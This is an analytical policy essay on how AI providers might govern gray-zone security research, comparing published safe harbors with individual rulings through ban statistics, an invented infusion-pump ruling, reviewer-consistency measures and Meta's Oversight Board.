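A researcher whose account has been closed can usually appeal only to the company that closed it. At Anthropic, a banned user logs in and fills out a form, and Anthropic says it will reply as soon as it can. The figures below come from the company's own reports, starting with *Platform Security* (2025). The late 2025 figures for appeals and reversals are taken from *Public Data. Public Sources*, where the campaign site No AI Lockout repeats them, and the percentages are calculated.

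| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | About 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic doesn't explain why. The periods may not be fully comparable, because the company mentions only violations of its usage policy in its reports on 2024 and early 2025, but also mentions its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves in later ones. Many users may have been banned only because they signed up from a country Anthropic doesn't serve.

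About 96% of banned accounts in early 2026 didn't appeal, which is the main reason we can't tell from the reversal rate how many bans were wrong. There were 42,000 wrongful bans if every wrongly banned user appealed and won, and about 1.2 million if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones. The true number is probably well below 1.2 million, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. But innocent users may not appeal either, especially if it is easier to switch to another provider.

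The outcome of an appeal doesn't prove whether the ban was a mistake. Anthropic may lift a justified ban to give someone a second chance, and because it reviews its own decisions, it may repeat an error when it rejects an appeal. The success rate of appeals roughly tripled in 2026, which could mean that the company made more mistakes or became more willing to correct them.

Anthropic also doesn't report how many banned users were researchers, and no count of bans can capture chilling.

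### Published conditions compared with individual answers

A safe harbor takes much less work to run than a system of individual rulings. Suppose 10,000 researchers test a provider's models in a year, and the provider's systems flag 2% of their accounts. The provider would have to review only 200 accounts under a safe harbor, instead of answering 10,000 requests for rulings. Each review may take longer than a ruling, because staff have to work out what the researcher has already done.

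Researchers can start at once under a safe harbor, whereas they have to wait for an advance ruling. But they find out only afterward whether the provider agrees that they met the conditions. This is a serious problem if the condition is "good faith" and the provider decides what that means, but a minor one if the condition is to report a flaw promptly, which anyone can verify.

The biggest advantage of a safe harbor is that it covers people who would never ask for a ruling, such as researchers who gain little personally from a project. But it does not protect people who don't meet its conditions.

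Attackers can claim to be researchers under either system. Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbor gives them no extra help, because they would fail its conditions when somebody examined their conduct. That argument is convincing for lawsuits, which come after the conduct anyway, but less convincing for accounts, since an attacker who keeps an account open during a review can do more damage. The sketch limits this risk by letting the company suspend even a registered account, but an honest researcher may then lose weeks of work before winning an appeal. A ruling body can turn an attacker away before the work starts if it detects the lie.

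The two systems also create precedent differently. A safe harbor applies to everyone from the day a provider publishes it, so the provider has already considered that many people will use it. A ruling body answers one person and then has to consider who else will rely on the answer. But whoever decides each case of a suspended account still has to interpret the safe harbor's conditions. Longpre and colleagues want companies to publish their criteria and the outcomes of appeals.

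### Applying this to the medical device

The safe harbors described above cover testing a model itself, so they don't apply to the researcher who wants a model's help with the medical device. But a provider could write a similar safe harbor for security work, promising not to close the account of anyone who tests a device they own, keeps it away from patients and hospital networks, uses no patient data, does no more than needed to confirm the flaw, and reports the flaw to the manufacturer.

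If the researcher has bought a second-hand unit and can test it on a workbench, these conditions are enough. The researcher can check them all without help, and the provider can check most of them later from the logs and the report. An individual ruling would add delay but hardly any certainty.

A researcher needs an individual answer if the unit sends data to the manufacturer's server and the flaw may be on that server. The researcher owns the unit but not the server, and the conditions don't say whether a test may include both. A researcher also needs an individual answer if the device is in use at a hospital that has agreed to the test but the manufacturer objects. HackerOne advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct beforehand, although its safe harbor is meant to make asking unnecessary for most people.

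The safe harbor also wouldn't change what the model's filters block. Even with a promise that the account would stay open, a researcher who needed a blocked exploit would still have to get into an access program.

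## How AI rulings would become precedents

If no safe harbor clearly applies, a researcher needs an individual ruling, and other people will want to know whether it covers them too. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI issues such rulings, so the example below is invented.

### A ruling on the medical device

Suppose the device is an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient's vein. The researcher suspects that the pump would act on false instructions and wants to use a model, Model A, to find out.

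| Part of the ruling | Content |
|---|---|
| Facts | The researcher owns a used pump and has the receipt. The pump is away from patients and off every outside network. A laptop will imitate the manufacturer's server. |
| Question | Is the pump's owner the "system owner" for this test, or must the manufacturer consent too? |
| Answer | The owner's consent is enough for the pump and the laptop. It does not cover the real server. |
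| Conditions | Use only Model A, stop once the flaw is confirmed, use no patient data, and report the flaw to the manufacturer within seven days. |
| Reasons | The test touches nobody else's system and cannot hurt a patient. Model A cannot turn a flaw in one pump into an attack on others without a lot of expert help. |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or sooner if the provider replaces Model A. |
| Redacted summary | The owner of an isolated medical device may use Model A to confirm a flaw in it, without the manufacturer's consent. The usual conditions on patient data and reporting apply. The answer depends on what Model A can do. |

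The summary leaves out the researcher's name, the brand and the flaw. It keeps the point about Model A because a reader who didn't know about it could rely on the ruling by mistake.

### Who could rely on it

Suppose the provider lets others rely on the ruling if their facts are materially indistinguishable, as US election law does. The provider then receives three more requests.

The owner of a used heart monitor wants to run the same kind of test with Model A, under the same conditions. The earlier ruling was about a pump, but its reasons don't depend on the type of device, so the owner can go ahead without a new ruling. However, they can rely on the earlier one only for the provider's reading of "system owner". If the model's safeguards block the work, they still have to pass the provider's vetting, because a ruling about someone else's pump is no evidence that they are honest.

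A tester who has borrowed a pump from a hospital and has a letter of consent can't rely on the earlier ruling alone. The original researcher owned their pump, so a receipt was enough. Now the provider must decide who can consent on the hospital's behalf, and the hospital may only be leasing the pump. The tester can still cite the ruling on the question of the manufacturer's consent and ask only about the letter.

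Finally, the original researcher wants to repeat the test with Model B, which is much stronger and can turn one confirmed flaw into a working attack on every pump of that type. The person, the pump and the consent are the same, but the ruling no longer applies because the provider assumed a model that couldn't do this. The provider might still approve the test, perhaps with a specialist watching, but it would have to weigh the risk again.

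If the provider had published only the answer, the heart monitor's owner might have given up, and the researcher with Model B might have gone ahead in good faith.

### Deciding from collected cases

A provider can look for the facts that matter before it publishes a ruling. In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng, Chen and colleagues proposed a way to do this for AI policy in general. They collected 33 legal questions that people might ask an AI, many from a Reddit forum. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which facts would change the kind of answer an AI should give. In a case about a mobile game company that sells its users' data, those facts included where the company operates and whether children play its games.

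Feng and colleagues then had GPT-4 write new versions of a question by varying one of these facts. The hospital's pump and Model B are variations of this kind, and a provider could work through a dozen of them in an afternoon. In the last step, members of the public rate possible responses, which range from a policy warning to a specific answer. The paper describes this process but doesn't test whether it leads to better decisions.

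*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), whose author has since begun working with that team, describes the main benefit as guiding an AI by detailed example. In *Case Law Grounding* (2023), Chen and Zhang tested a related idea by asking 95 people to judge online comments on behalf of five groups. Participants from three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove a comment, and participants from two other groups rated how toxic a post was. Some worked from written guidelines. Others saw 15 similar past cases and marked the ones that applied, and the marked cases determined the decision.

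Past cases outperformed guidelines by 16 to 23 percentage points in four of the five groups. When language models did the same work, the gain in those groups was 21 to 33 points. The fifth group, a Reddit forum that tolerates a lot of ambiguous content, showed no clear difference.

The improvement in those four groups came from making the cases binding. People who looked at the past cases but then decided freely did no better than people with guidelines. This suggests that a provider won't get consistent rulings just by having its staff read old ones.

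Chen and Zhang counted a decision as accurate if it matched what the group had already decided. This measures consistency well, but a body that copied bad rulings would also score well. Whether to remove a comment is also much easier to judge than the risk of an exploit.

### How approvals drift

Precedents can drift even if every decision looks reasonable. Suppose a ruling body compares each request with the nearest earlier approval and accepts up to 10% more risk. After eight such steps, it could be allowing about 2.1 times (1.1⁸) the risk it first approved, without anyone having decided to double it. Drift can also make a body stricter. If each refusal covers projects 10% less risky than the last refusal did, the threshold for refusal falls to 43% of its original level in eight steps.

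Nobody seems to have measured drift in rulings on AI use, though Raskolnikov described similar drift among tax lawyers. In the closest experimental evidence, Chen and Zhang found that results became erratic when a decision rested on only one or three past cases. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but they are a reason not to rely on the single nearest ruling.

The most direct remedy is to test every request against the original rule. Suppose each new request is 10% riskier than the last, and the body refuses anything more than 25% riskier than the first approval. It can approve the first two requests, at 1.1 and 1.21 times the original risk, but must refuse the third, at 1.33. Real reviewers can't measure risk this precisely, but they can ask whether the reasons for the first ruling hold for the new request, rather than whether it resembles the last one approved.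 If the original rule proves too strict, the provider can change it openly.

Expiry dates limit how long a bad ruling does harm, but they can make drift worse. Suppose the body approves one further step every three months and each ruling lasts a year. After two years, the four rulings still in force allow between 1.6 and 2.1 times the original risk. The earlier, stricter rulings have expired, so a reviewer who looks only at current precedents won't see them. Expiry helps only if the body decides each renewal afresh under the original rule.

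Reviewing rulings whenever the model changes addresses risk that grows without any new approvals. If Model B doubles the risk of every permitted test, the eighth approval now allows 4.3 times the original risk. But these reviews don't address drift between releases, and a provider that releases models every few months could spend all its time on them. The provider could save work by separating the two kinds of reasoning in the pump ruling. The meaning of "system owner" doesn't depend on the model, so only the part about what Model A can do needs review.

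### Measuring consistency

To find out whether its reviewers agree, a ruling body can give a random sample of requests to two of them, who decide without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they review 100 requests with these results:

| | Reviewer B approves | Reviewer B denies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A approves | 70 | 9 | 79 |
| Reviewer A denies | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

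They agree on 82% of the requests, which sounds good. But two people who each approve 79% of everything will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of requests on which the reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same approval rate but chose at random. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

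By chance, both reviewers would approve 0.79 × 0.79 = 62.4% of requests and both would deny 0.21 × 0.21 = 4.4%, so the expected agreement, pₑ, is about 0.668. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668), or about 0.46, which means the reviewers achieve a little less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Reviewer A denied 21 requests, and Reviewer B would have approved nine of them, or about 43%.

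*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found the same problem in AI systems that grade other models' answers. These systems gave most answers the same label, such as "safe", so their raw agreement rate greatly overstated how well they agreed.

Human reviewers can agree more often than the pair above. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people judged whether AI responses broke a specified rule. Pairs of them agreed on 88.9% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.76. Raw agreement was only seven percentage points higher than in the example, but kappa was far higher because the *EUDAIMONIA* figures imply a chance agreement of only about 54%.

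A sample of 100 is also small. By the usual approximation, the true kappa in the example could be anywhere from about 0.23 to 0.68, and halving that range would take four times as many double reviews. A provider could learn more from the same effort by planting matched requests, such as the same pump test from a large security firm and from an independent researcher. Different answers would be direct evidence of unequal treatment.

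### Would AI reviewers be more consistent?

A provider would be tempted to let a model write the rulings. The most striking evidence for doing so comes from *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), which used GPT-5 to repeat an experiment where 61 US federal judges decided which state's law applied to a car accident. Some judges applied a firm rule and others a looser standard. The judges reached the legally correct answer 52% of the time, while GPT-5 did so in all 200 runs, under both the rule and the standard.

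One state capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, while the victim's losses came to $750,000. The law called for the cap in 46% of the judges' cases, but they applied it in only 31%. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges sometimes departed from the law to do justice, and that the standard may have left them room to do so. An AI reviewer might apply a badly written usage policy with perfect consistency.

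In Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026), the older GPT-4o also followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic a defendant was, unlike 31 federal judges. In both experiments, though, the researchers supplied the facts and the law, whereas people making gray-zone requests choose what to reveal and how to word it. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models' readings of legal language changed with the wording of the question. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri et al., 2026) found that models tend to trust false information that looks authoritative, so a dishonest requester might cite a ruling that doesn't exist. A provider can prevent this by having the model check every citation against the provider's own register.

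An AI reviewer also has to notice missing facts. If a request doesn't mention who owns the pump, the reviewer should ask. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), which draws on the training materials for Colorado's unemployment claims staff, describes spotting such gaps as familiar to human adjudicators but "treacherous" for AI.

Vague rules cause disagreement among models too. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for model behavior. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two reviewers, was 0.42, slightly below the invented pair's. They split over a homeschool science curriculum that contained nothing false but left out evolution and climate change, so they had to decide whether an omission can break a rule about being factual. Rewriting the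 rule might settle that question, but adding more reviewers would not.

Agreement among reviewers doesn't prove that they are right. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges and two independent clinicians assessed whether 50 responses handled uncertainty appropriately. The clinicians approved 52% and 70% of the responses, and all four AI judges approved more than the stricter clinician, by 14 to 32 percentage points. A provider should therefore give reviewers some test requests whose right answer it already knows, such as one supported by a forged letter of consent.

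There is less evidence on people who work with AI help. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with eight Colorado adjudicators. A model drafted questions for them to send to claimants and employers when facts were missing. On average, the model made the adjudicators neither faster nor better. But two of them said it often helped them spot topics to ask about, and those two improved enough to close the gap with their colleagues. This hints that AI help could make decisions more consistent, but the evidence comes from only two people, whom the researchers singled out by their survey answers.

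*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which measured speed and randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to get an AI assistant or not. Districts with a typical share of judges who had both the assistant and training in its use resolved 6.3% more cases, and appeals fell slightly. The drop in appeals might reflect better decisions, but it doesn't show that two judges would have decided the same case alike. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research on older decision aids for bail and sentencing and finds modest effects at most. For now, the safest use of AI in a ruling body is probably to find similar past rulings and flag missing facts, while a person makes the decision.

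### Precedent at Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has more experience than any other AI provider of turning individual rulings into rules. Since 2020, the Oversight Board, an independent panel that Meta set up, has reviewed the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Unlike advance rulings, the board's decisions come after the fact, but Meta still has to work out which other posts each one covers.

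The Oversight Board's charter, as quoted in the digital rights law database CYRILLA, requires Meta to carry out each decision and treats earlier decisions as "highly persuasive" when the facts or policies are substantially similar. Meta deals with the post itself within seven days, according to Facebook's *Responding to the Oversight Board’s First Decisions* (2021). It then looks for "identical content with parallel context", such as the same image shared with the same sentiment. Meta applies the decision to those posts only where this is technically and operationally possible, and it acknowledges that its systems miss some similar posts. The board's broader recommendations aren't binding, but Meta promises in *Oversight Board recommendations* to answer each one publicly within 60 days.

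Meta therefore has a lot of control over how far a precedent reaches. An AI provider would have even more, because software can match copies of an image far more easily than it can tell whether two hospitals gave the same consent. A user could more easily hold the provider to a ruling if the contract stated who may rely on that ruling.

*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* points out that the board's decisions look like court rulings but "technically bind no one". Even so, the board has built up a detailed body of precedent. Huang (2024), in *Mapping the Jurisprudence of the Facebook Court*, found that within three years the board had adopted a test of whether a restriction is proportionate, and that it rigorously required Meta to use the least intrusive means.

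It is harder to tell whether the board treats similar cases alike. Chala (2026), in *Platform Oversight in Practice*, coded 147 of the board's decisions from 2020 to 2025 and found no significant difference in outcomes by language or region. This is only weak evidence of equal treatment. Chala could use just 72 fully reviewed cases to study how often the board overturned Meta, and 75 of the 147 decisions didn't state the language of the post. Comparing whole groups also can't show whether the board gave two nearly identical posts the same answer.

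Precedents can also accumulate unevenly. In Chala's data, three policy areas, including hate speech, account for about 70% of the decisions with a labeled policy, while fraud and bullying rarely appear. The board picks its cases, but a ruling body mostly answers whoever asks, so if security firms send most of the requests, there will be many precedents on testing clients' networks and few on used pumps.

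### What to publish

Secret tax rulings gave an advantage to firms that had private collections of them, and secret AI rulings would probably do the same. But publishing everything about the pump could expose a flaw that the manufacturer hasn't fixed, and it would also show impostors which story would get them a favorable ruling.

| What the provider publishes | Guidance for honest users | Check on equal treatment | Help for attackers |
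|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Best, because every relevant fact is there | Strong | High: may reveal the flaw, the method and the checks |
| Redacted summary | Good, if it keeps the reasons | Partial, because a missing fact may explain a difference | Moderate: reveals which facts lead to approval |
| Statistics | Almost none | Shows gaps between groups, but not whether their requests were alike | Low |

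The ruling body in the earlier illustration receives 9,950 honest requests and 50 malicious ones. Suppose summaries teach impostors enough to double their success rate from 10% to 20%, so the body approves five more of them. Suppose the summaries also teach honest people which documents to send, so false denials fall from 5% to 3%. The body would then make 199 fewer false denials, or about 40 for each extra impostor approved, not counting people who no longer need to ask. That tradeoff looks acceptable for tests on a single unplugged pump but not for work on dangerous viruses.

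For most gray-zone security work, redacted summaries seem the best choice. The provider can safely publish the conditions on conduct, such as keeping the pump off a network, because an impostor who follows them does little harm. It should not disclose how it verifies a receipt or a letter. It should also publish summaries of its refusals, since people can't find the limits of a rule from approvals alone. If even a summary would point to an unfixed flaw, the provider can withhold it until the manufacturer issues a fix.

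Some summaries can be short. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* page offers in-depth decisions for standard cases and shorter ones for cases where Meta has already reversed its decision. An AI provider could likewise explain its first ruling on a question in full and summarize later rulings on the same point in one line each.

A provider could publish statistics alongside its summaries, such as how often it approves requests from firms and from individuals, how long applicants wait, and how closely two reviewers of the same request agree, measured by kappa. For the most dangerous biological work, where even a summary might help an attacker, statistics may be all it can safely publish. An outside auditor could then read the full rulings in confidence and report whether similar requests got similar answers.
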